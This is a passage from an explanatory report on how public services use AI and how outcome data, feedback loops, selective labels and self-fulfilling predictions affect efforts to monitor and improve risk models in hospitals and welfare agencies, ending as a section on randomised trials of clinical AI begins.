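# AI in Public Services: What Real-World Outcome Data Can Teach About Safety

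## Where public services use AI, and the case for learning from outcomes

Public services are the services that governments provide, pay for or closely regulate, such as hospitals, roads and social security. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that once depended on the judgment of a nurse, a driver or a benefits officer. US federal agencies alone listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Sidhu and Merluzzi's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026). About half of recent entries are for internal work such as finance and staffing, so the count is only a loose guide to how much public services use AI.

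No test before launch can show every effect that AI in public services will have on people. Regulators and developers therefore put considerable weight on monitoring results after launch so they can find and fix faults. Aviation has used this method for decades. Whether it works for AI depends on details that differ a lot between a hospital ward and a welfare office.

### The systems

Hospitals and clinics use risk scores and decision support. A risk score is a model's numerical estimate of how likely an event is for a person or case, such as a patient's chance of a heart attack. Decision support goes further and suggests what to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates much medical software as a device, outlined the range of such software in an August 2026 discussion paper. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered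 Medical Devices* (2026), the range runs from a cardiovascular risk score, which is the least directive, to software that prescribes drugs on its own.

Driverless vehicles carry people or goods. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis on ordinary streets in several US cities.

Welfare agencies also use risk scores, mostly to choose whom to investigate. The city of Rotterdam scored its social-assistance recipients for several years until 2021, and called in people with high scores for questioning. Bigger programmes need models to handle the volume. At the US agency that runs the public health insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid, roughly 250 models and 500 staff help to review four to five million claims a day, according to Sidhu and Merluzzi. With 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day for each staff member, people can properly review very few of them.

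Fully automated benefit decisions are made without an official. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a computer averaged people's yearly income over fortnights, compared the result with the income they had reported, and raised debts based on the difference. The arithmetic was so simple that many people would not call it AI, but the harm it caused is just as relevant to anyone who automates decisions.

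Language-model assistants answer questions or draft text for staff or the public. New York City launched one in 2023 to tell business owners about city rules.

Private firms, including Waymo and most makers of medical software, run some of these systems. This report covers them because they serve the public or can endanger it, and public regulators oversee them.

### Outcomes, labels and errors

Outcome data are records of what happened to people after a system acted, such as deaths, crashes, or benefit decisions that a tribunal later overturned. A process measure shows how well somebody did the work, such as the share of diagnoses that were correct. Process measures can improve when outcomes don't. A scan-reading tool may find more tumours without anybody living longer, for instance if the extra tumours would never have done harm. Sidhu and Merluzzi give an example from welfare, where a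 system that catches more fraud has still failed if it wrongly cuts off eligible people.

A label is the recorded answer that developers use to train or check a model. For a benefit claim, it might be an investigator's finding that the agency overpaid, which can be wrong because investigators make mistakes. The base rate is the share of all cases in which an event, such as an overpayment, occurs.

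In a hypothetical agency, 50 of 1,000 claims contain an overpayment, a base rate of 5%. A model flags 135 of the claims for investigation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim contains an overpayment | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Claim is correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a correct claim that the model flags, and here there are 95. They make up 10% of the 950 correct claims (the false positive rate), 9.5% of all 1,000 claims (the false positive share), and about 70% of the 135 flagged claims (the false discovery rate). The agency can therefore truthfully announce that its model flags only 10% of correct claims, even though about 70% of its investigations concern people whose claims were correct.

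The low base rate causes this gap. With base rate b, false positive rate f and a share c of overpayments caught, the false discovery rate is f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + cb). If the same model is run on a group in which 20% of claims contain an overpayment, it flags 160 claims correctly and 80 wrongly, so the false discovery rate falls to one in three.

Real alarms can perform worse than the invented one. US air traffic controllers get an alert when software calculates that two aircraft may come too close. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites an estimate, based on a study of 607 such alerts, that 81–87% were a nuisance. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The figure is close to a false discovery rate but not quite one, because many of the alerts were valid under the software's rules but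 told controllers nothing they could use. Frequent nuisance alerts are dangerous because people may stop reacting to alerts.

In practice nobody can fill in the whole table, because the agency investigates only the 135 flagged claims and never learns which of the other 865 contained an overpayment. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. This can result from drift, which is a change over time in the data, in practice or in the model's accuracy. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI devices lists changes in clinical practice, patient mix and hospital infrastructure among the causes of drift.

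### The learning loop

Learning from outcomes takes five steps, and the aviation industry went through all of them when it dealt with a fault in terrain-warning systems, which alert pilots who fly too close to the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration describes the episode in *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), an account of its own methods.

1. Record what happened. Pilots used voluntary reporting schemes to report alerts that they thought wrong or overcautious.
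2. Attribute it to the system or to something else. Analysts worked out what set off the alert when the aircraft was in no danger.
3. Change the system. A joint team of government and industry drew up two fixes.
4. Check that the change worked. Reports of nuisance alerts fell.
5. Tell others. The data programme behind this work covers operators of 99% of US commercial flights, and the joint team's fixes are there for every airline to adopt.

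The fall in reports is weaker evidence than a fall in alerts would be, because pilots may have tired of reporting.

The public record on outcomes from medical AI is thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial register and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Hospitals may be monitoring more devices privately, which this kind of search would miss, but others can't learn from results that aren't shared.

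Unless someone works out what caused an outcome, an AI tool can be wrongly credited or blamed for it. For example, deaths on a ward may fall after a hospital introduces a risk score, but only because it hired more nurses in the same month. The hospital could then keep the tool and recommend it to others even though it had no effect.

Records can also pile up without anyone acting on them. A clear example, though it does not concern AI, is the collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. Investigators reviewed about 944,100 commercial operations at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, according to Axios' *NTSB "urgently" recommends permanent helicopter traffic restrictions near DCA* (2025). They found over 15,200 occasions on which a helicopter and an airplane came within one nautical mile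 horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about one for every 62 takeoffs or landings. On two helicopter routes, Homendy counts 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025.

In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB faults the FAA for not sufficiently analysing data that existed before the crash, not correcting the hazard in time, and passing over recommendations from local controllers. The NTSB's probable cause includes the failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data. The FAA also took part in repairing the terrain warnings, so an organisation that learns well from outcome data in one area won't necessarily do so in another.

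Sometimes the institution lacks the means to change anything. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two screening tools in a large public education system, one that estimates children's body measurements from photographs and one that looks for signs of learning difficulty in recorded speech. Both did well technically but then stalled, partly because there were no settled routes for referring the children they would flag. The paper also rightly treats a funded plan for retraining the model as a condition of wider use, because an agency that cannot pay for retraining cannot correct the faults that outcome data reveal.

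A fix that nobody checks may do nothing or create a new problem. For example, terrain warnings were introduced to prevent a common kind of crash, but their false alarms began to make pilots less attentive. If nobody shares the lesson, every hospital has to learn it from its own patients. Laws vary in what they require operators to record and disclose.

### Who argues for it

Medical regulators start from the limits of testing. Makers mostly evaluate AI devices on past records or fixed data sets, and the FDA says these methods "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Its answer is a life-cycle approach, in which makers must keep showing that a device is safe and effective while it is in use. The agency set this out in draft guidance in January 2025, as Al-Faruque reported in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025).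 The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finalising it among its top priorities for the coming fiscal year, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024) calls for recurrent local monitoring, which makes sense because a device's performance can drift at one hospital but not at another nearby.

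The argument is harder to apply to generative AI, which composes text or images in response to open-ended requests. The FDA concedes, in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for representative testing to be practical. The discussion paper of August 2026 therefore asks whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring after it. Crowell & Moring list three possible parts of that monitoring: repeating the original tests against set thresholds, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. As described, all three are process measures, so a maker could carry them out faithfully without learning what happened to any patient.

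None of this is policy yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's approach to AI devices in general also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and that the key guidance took years to follow. ECRI, a US nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, its chief executive said in November 2026. He gave no timetable and was still looking for hospitals to take part, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a device goes wrong.

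Aviation has a track record of learning from outcomes. The fatality risk in US commercial flying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and the FAA credits much of this to the joint safety team it formed with the industry in 1997. It also credits new aircraft and regulations, so we can't tell from that figure how much learning from outcomes contributed. Worldwide, there were 46 accidents in 2024, seven of them fatal, or 1.13 accidents per million flights, according to an industry count cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. With so few crashes to study, the industry turned to near misses and minor faults, which it learns about largely because staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA (2016), has published an account of the shared data programme and how aviation uses it to check that fixes work.

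AI developers make a bolder claim, that releasing AI systems helps make them safer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once held back a language model, GPT-2, because it feared misuse. It now favours "iterative deployment", which means releasing steadily more capable systems and applying the lessons from each to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company has some experience to support this. After it had given outsiders access to its models for two years, its 2022 *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took forms other than those the company had feared most. Forecasting alone would have missed these forms of misuse.

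The case for learning from outcomes depends on lessons from today's models holding for tomorrow's. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and says that some future models may carry unacceptable risks, in which case it might restrict them to trusted users or closed settings. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks OpenAI's document is strong given its assumptions, but disagrees with several of them. OpenAI also says that it borrows its layered safeguards from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, are less sure of the resemblance, and find that the safety practices emerging for the most advanced models are often out of line with established risk management.

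Continuity also matters to hospitals and benefits offices, because many will build their assistants on a model they rent. When the supplier updates the model, outcome data collected before the update describe a different system. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers would detect such a change, as Covington notes.

The main objection to learning from outcomes is that people are harmed in the process, and few of them agreed to take part. Some failures are also too rare, slow or well hidden to show up in outcome data before the damage is large.

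## Theory: why a system's own actions distort the outcomes it learns from

Learning from outcomes is simplest when a prediction doesn't affect what it predicts. A forecast doesn't change whether it rains, so a forecaster can compare the forecast with the weather and improve. But when a hospital uses a risk score, staff treat the patients it flags before anyone knows how they would have fared without treatment. The recorded outcome is then partly a result of the score. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) see this as a major reason why so few models built for intensive care have improved patients' outcomes, even though many predict accurately.

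Statisticians have identified several ways this feedback misleads. All of them can occur even when records are kept carefully, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix any of them.

### Treatment that works looks like error

Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Without that treatment, the hit rate (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) would be 30%. If staff treat all 1,000 and prevent half of the deteriorations, 150 patients deteriorate and the hit rate is 15%, even though the model flagged the same patients.

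An analyst who sees only the hit rate will suspect drift and usually refit the model to recent records. The refitted model estimates these patients' risk at 15%. If staff treat only patients who score above 20%, they stop treating this group, and 300 deteriorate again. The next refit raises the estimate back to 30%, and staff resume treatment. The number of deteriorations alternates between 150 and 300, although continued treatment could have kept it at 150.

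Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use the term "naive updating" for replacing a score with a new one fitted to records that the old score has influenced. Naive updating mistakes errors caused by the intervention for errors caused by a change in the world. In their flu vaccine example, a risk assessment leads to mass vaccination, flu becomes rare, and a fresh assessment of the same population suggests that vaccination is unnecessary. Their second example is closer to what a hospital might miss. If a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors take patients off it, and a new score that links patients' original prescriptions to their later admissions will underestimate how dangerous the drug is.

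A sharp cut-off such as 20% is an extreme case. Liley and colleagues analyse a smoother one, in which staff do more for a patient the higher the score. Write s for the current score and h(s) for the rate of deterioration that follows when staff act on it. With plenty of data, refitting replaces s with h(s). A higher score brings more treatment, so h(s) falls as s rises, and exactly one score satisfies h(s) = s. If a one-point rise near that score lowers the observed rate by more than a point, repeated refitting leaves the scores swinging between two values, but if it lowers the rate by less than a point, the swings die away.

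A score that settles at an accurate value can still lead to more harm than one that was never updated. Suppose staff treat a share of the flagged patients equal to twice the score, so that a score of 30% leads them to treat 60%. Treatment halves the risk, so the deterioration rate is h(s) = 0.30 × (1 − s). The first score of 30% leads to 210 deteriorations. Successive refits then give 21%, 23.7% and 22.9%, and the score settles at about 23.1%, which matches the deterioration rate when staff act on it. But 231 patients now deteriorate, 21 more than if the hospital had never updated the model, because the lower score leads staff to treat 46% of the group instead of 60%. Liley and colleagues give a separate example in which a settled score prevents less harm than the hospital's budget allows.

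Feedback can also make a better model look worse than the one it replaces. In a simulation, Liley and colleagues first used a crude model that sorted patients into two risk levels. Its predictions were off by 12.4 percentage points on average. They replaced it with a more flexible model that would have been off by 5.6 points if nobody had intervened. But the new model learned from records made while the crude model was already guiding treatment, and its error was 19.7 points. A hospital comparing 12.4 with 19.7 would conclude that it should have kept the old model.

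Balcarcel and colleagues describe a realistic case from general hospital wards, in which a model warns that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure holds, and the warning is counted as a false alarm. The models that prompt the most effective treatment may therefore score worst after launch, and doctors may abandon them as a result. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians follow it closely and the model's accuracy falls, the drop may mean that the treatment works.

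Liley and colleagues call the life-cycle approach that the FDA proposed in 2019 "potentially seriously flawed". That approach would let makers update models as long as they monitor performance. The criticism applies to scores that guide treatment. Refitting a score to recent records is safe if doctors use it only to tell patients what to expect, as with some heart-surgery scores, because the score doesn't affect anyone's care.

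### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

In the sepsis case, the model flags people for more care. Other models direct care away from people with a poor outlook, usually because the treatment is scarce or hard on the patient. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer this way, to spare patients treatment that seems futile. Patients then do worse without the care, and their outcomes make the model's predictions look better.

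van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use less of it. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours are also the ones that respond to radiotherapy. The centre now treats the patients who gain nothing and withholds treatment from those who would benefit.

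Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Before the model is introduced, the fast-growing group receives radiotherapy, and 100 of the 200 patients die within six months. Afterwards, that group no longer receives it, and 120 die.

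The standard accuracy measure, the AUC (area under the curve), improves from 0.60 to 0.71. It measures discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who have an outcome from people who don't. Here, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It rises because the model had predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and without radiotherapy they do even worse, which makes survivors easier to tell apart from patients who died.

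van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after launch, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They then prove when the two go together, in a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment helps everybody at least a little and the hospital reserves it for people with a good outlook, the model will always be self-fulfilling, however accurate or inaccurate it was on past records. In their numerical experiments, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC, and this happened without one group responding much more strongly to treatment than the other.

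In this setting, someone who knows whom the hospital used to treat and which way the AUC moved can work out whether the model did harm:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
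| Patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the first row. The last row covers a hospital that introduces a new treatment for high-risk patients, where a fall in AUC is a good sign. A rule such as "withdraw the model if its AUC drops" would therefore remove some of the most useful models and keep some of the most dangerous. The table is reliable only when its assumptions hold, and real hospitals seldom start from treating everyone or no one.

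Calibration may seem a safer thing to watch. A model is calibrated if predicted and observed rates agree, so that of the patients it scores at 20%, about 20% have the event. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after launch is of no use for deciding on treatment. The argument is short. If the model is calibrated on past records, its prediction for each group equals that group's old outcome rate. If it is still calibrated after launch, the same prediction equals the new rate. So the old and new rates are equal, and nobody's outlook has changed. For any group, moreover,

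change in outcome rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment.

The left side is zero only if the model had no effect on the group's outcomes, either because the hospital treats the group as it did before or because it changed the treatment of people for whom treatment makes no difference.

A useful model of this kind therefore has to lose its calibration. The sepsis model predicted more cases of low blood pressure than doctors then saw, and the difference is the benefit of using it. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but using it harmed them, and 20% survived. Poor calibration after launch shows that something changed, but somebody has to check how the patients fared to learn whether the change was for the better.

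The theorem assumes that each score corresponds to one kind of patient. If two equal-sized groups share a score of 30%, and the event rate falls to 20% in one and rises to 40% in the other, the model stays calibrated even though its use helps one group and harms the other. The theorem also covers only models that predict what will happen under the care patients already receive. A model that predicts what would happen without treatment can stay correct for years, but only data from untreated patients can confirm this.

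Retraining can perpetuate the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Based on past records, the model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients are denied ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0% survival for the group. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the records can't show the improvement because no one in the group receives ECMO.

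### Cases that nobody checks

Treatment changes the outcome itself. Investigating a benefit claim does not change the claim, but the answers are missing for claims that nobody investigates, a problem called selective labels.

Say an agency receives 10,000 claims, its model picks 700 for investigation, and investigators find overpayments in 210, a hit rate of 30%. The agency doesn't know how many of the other 9,300 claims contain overpayments. If 90 do, the model has caught 70% of all overpayments, and if 930 do, it has caught 18%. The agency's records are the same in both cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

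Training a new model on such records makes the distortion worse. For example, self-employed people and pensioners might both have overpayments in 5% of their claims, while the current model sends investigators almost only to the self-employed. Nearly every overpayment on file then belongs to a self-employed person. If developers count unexamined claims as correct, the next model will rate pensioners as almost free of overpayments. If they train only on past investigations, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model, they have very few pensioners to learn from. Either way, developers cannot tell from the records that the two groups have the same overpayment rate.

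The agency can correct for this by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. Suppose it checks 300 of the 9,300 and finds overpayments in six, or 2%. That rate suggests the model missed about 186 overpayments in all and caught roughly 53% of the total. Because the estimate rests on only six cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 400, and the share caught anywhere from a third to three quarters. Halving this uncertainty would take a sample about four times as large.

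Random checks burden the people selected. Of the 300 in the sample, 294 had made correct claims and given no cause for suspicion, yet they had to find documents, answer questions and perhaps wait for money. In a sample of 1,200, the number would be about 1,176. An agency should keep the checks as light as it can. But random selection gives every unflagged claimant the same chance of being checked, about 3% in the smaller sample, whereas investigators who follow a faulty model check the same kinds of people year after year. The agency can also use the results to retrain the model, because the old model's choices don't shape a random sample.

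Random sampling doesn't correct investigators' errors. Their findings are only a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for the truth, and investigators who suspect one group more than another will judge the sampled cases with the same bias. Random sampling also isn't always possible. A court, for example, can't release defendants at random to see who reoffends. D'Amour discusses statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for such settings and tried out in criminal justice. Methods like these extract more information from existing records, but they reveal little about a kind of case that no one has ever examined unless researchers add an assumption about it.

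### Where repeated retraining ends up

A more general theory covers both naive updating and self-fulfilling predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a traffic forecast leads drivers to take other roads, which changes the traffic. A bank charges more interest to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. The theory is about what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model on data that its previous model helped to produce.

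Each round of retraining picks the model that best fits the data produced under the current one. A stable point is a model that stays the same when it is retrained on the data produced by its own use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it gives rise to cannot refute. This is reassuring to anyone who wants a model to stop changing, but it is also concerning because the data will always support a stable model, regardless of how the model affects people.

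Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to loans. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. At the ordinary interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. The bank sets each group's interest rate according to its score, the predicted chance of default. Every ten points a score is above 50% raises the group's actual default rate by two points, and every ten points below lowers it by two. The first model scores risky borrowers at 70%, and the higher interest raises their default rate to 74%. The bank retrains the model, which now scores them at 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the score settles at 75%, and 75% default.

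This is a stable point, and the bank's predictions are now perfectly calibrated. Yet one risky borrower in 20 defaults only because of the score. The bank cannot detect this from its current data, because all of its risky borrowers pay the higher rate.

Perdomo and colleagues contrast the stable model with the optimal one, which has the smallest prediction error once its own influence is taken into account. In the loan example, the optimal model gives risky borrowers an 83% chance of default, and 77% of them default. It is less well calibrated than the stable model, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to whether borrowers are better off. An agency that wants fewer defaults or deaths has to aim for that explicitly, because it won't follow from accuracy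 alone.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a single stable point if people's response to the model is gradual, and weak enough relative to how sharply the training procedure penalises a poor fit. In the loan example, each round shrinks the remaining gap to a fifth of its previous size. When the response is weak, the stable and optimal models are also close together. If any one of the conditions is missing, convergence can fail. In the paper's simplest counterexample, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much like the hospital with the 20% cut-off.

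Public services often use cut-offs. Wisconsin schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and graduation rates jump at that threshold, according to earlier research cited in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026). A jump breaks the condition that the response be gradual. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the response is too strong, finding a stable model can also be computationally intractable, even where one exists. The task belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

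Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution choose at random among the models it has produced over time, instead of looking for one stable model. They prove that this mixture is close to stable however people respond, provided the training method has "no regret", meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well as the best single model would have done in hindsight. Several common methods have this property. For many measures of error, one of them is retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch.

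Their theorem settles whether stability is achievable, but a stable system can still produce bad outcomes. For example, suppose the hospital with the 20% cut-off refits its score to all its past records. The score starts at 30%, so staff treat patients and 15% deteriorate. The pooled average becomes the new score and falls to 22.5%, so staff treat again, and the average falls to 20%. The score is no longer above the cut-off, so treatment stops for a round. The hospital then settles into a pattern of two treated rounds followed by one untreated round, with the score hovering just above 20%. This pattern is stable because no other single score would fit the accumulated records better. On average, 200 in every 1,000 patients deteriorate, while treating everyone would have kept the number at 150.

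Perdomo and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is in use. This matters when applying the theory to real services, where data change through drift as well as feedback from the model, and the records mix the two.

### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to exclude some people from the system. Liley and colleagues propose a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, so that it can't affect their care. Analysts can work out afterwards which of them would have been flagged. Suppose 100 would have been, and 30 of those deteriorate. The hospital learns that the underlying risk is still around 30% (plausibly 22% to 40%, with 100 patients) and that treatment caused the fall to 15% among treated patients. The drawback is that treatment would have prevented 15 of the 30 deteriorations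 in the hold-out set.

Liley and colleagues say that withholding the score from some patients needs careful ethical thought. The objection is strongest where doctors already know that acting on the score helps. Until that has been tested, the held-out patients may be losing nothing and may even be safer, as patients with fast-growing tumours at the cancer centre would have been without the score.

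A cluster-randomised trial applies the same logic to whole wards or teams. Some get the model, others don't, and researchers compare how patients fare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use, since it measures the effect on patients directly and requires no assumption about why doctors treat some patients and not others. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and that they can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. They add that results from one hospital may not carry over to another.

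Where nobody can randomise, analysts can try to allow for treatment when they monitor a model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, do this for models that predict what would happen under standard care. They monitor only the patients who received standard care, because extra treatment has not altered those outcomes. These patients mostly have low scores, and the mix of scores shifts as doctors come to trust the model more or less. Overall accuracy would change with this mix even if the model were as good as ever. Feng and colleagues therefore check whether patients with a given score still have the predicted event at the same rate as before.

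Their method is a cumulative sum, a running total long used in factories to catch a machine going out of adjustment. In a simplified version, each untreated patient adds the difference between the outcome and the model's prediction. A patient scored at 10% adds 0.9 if they deteriorate and −0.1 if they don't. If the model is right, about ten in 100 such patients deteriorate, and the total stays near zero. If the true risk has risen to 20%, the total climbs by about ten for every 100 patients. The method finds the largest build-up since any possible starting date and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. Simulations set the limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays at a chosen level, such as 10%.

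This works only if one of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same score and the same other recorded factors in the analysis, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. This can easily fail, because doctors often see things that the records leave out. The second, weaker assumption allows doctors to pick out sicker patients for unrecorded reasons, as long as the resulting distortion stays constant. Suppose patients scored at 10% have a true risk of 10%, but only 8% of those left untreated deteriorate, because doctors spot and treat the worst cases. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 13% and the two-point gap hasn't changed, the true risk has risen by five points.

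In one simulation, Feng and colleagues had doctors rely too much on the model, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than it did with more sceptical doctors, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. When the error affected low-risk patients just as much, heavy reliance caused little or no delay. In another simulation, they broke the assumption of a constant distortion just as the model went wrong, and the method's power to detect the fault dropped by 30%.

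They also ran the method on real records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, as if a model predicting nausea after anaesthesia had been in use. Patients counted as untreated if they had received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and did not update it. Monitoring began in December 2019, the running total started to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The pandemic had changed who was having surgery and how healthy they were, and the anaesthesia department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs. The method couldn't identify which of these changes was responsible. A hospital would have waited months for the alarm and would still have needed people to find the cause and decide what to do.

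Another option is to build a model that makes predictions under intervention, which estimate how a patient would do with a treatment and without it. At the cancer centre, such a model would have shown that radiotherapy offered a gain of 20 percentage points to patients with fast-growing tumours and none to the others, and the patients who stood to gain would have received it. Balcarcel and colleagues note that these models ideally need data from randomised trials. Developers who use ordinary records have to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

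For decisions to stop treatment, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) offers the more modest idea of retraining the model with less weight on outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. This leaves less data to learn from and requires hospitals to record which decisions a prediction influenced. Even if it works, the model is still about as prone to self-fulfilling predictions as doctors already are.

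All of these remedies are easier to apply if someone also counts what happens to people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that regulators' monitoring plans in the United States and Europe focus mostly on how well models predict. At the cancer centre, accuracy rose while deaths went from 100 to 120, and counting deaths for each type of tumour would have prompted someone to ask why. Before-and-after counts can mislead, because other policies change and outcomes follow long-term trends. They are more informative if the hospital also records who received treatment before and after the model was introduced. The centre's records would then show that deaths rose only among patients with fast-growing tumours, the group that no longer received radiotherapy.

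## Randomised trials of AI in health care

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without a system, which before-and-after counts can't. Chance decides which patients, clinicians or days get the system, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck, and statisticians can work out how big a difference luck might plausibly produce. The comparison is valid even if the model's predictions are self-fulfilling.

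*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a non-randomised study. Software raised alerts for 2,906 patients on general hospital wards. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and the researchers compared these patients with the rest. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients who got a prompt response (1.06% against 2.07%). But staff chose whom to respond to, so the study could understate the benefit if they went first to the sickest patients, or overstate it if they responded mostly on well-staffed shifts. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, raises the same concern about a similar study of sepsis alerts. The cardiac arrest researchers could adjust only for recorded differences between patients. Every patient in their comparison had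 triggered an alert, so the study at best measures the value of responding to one.

Trials of decision support often randomise clinicians or wards instead of patients, since a clinician who gets good advice about one patient may remember it when treating the next. These trials need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A hundred of them therefore provide less information than a hundred patients of different clinicians.

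### AI Consult in Kenya: fewer errors

The best-documented test of a language model in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic patient record. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means there is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but does not have to follow.

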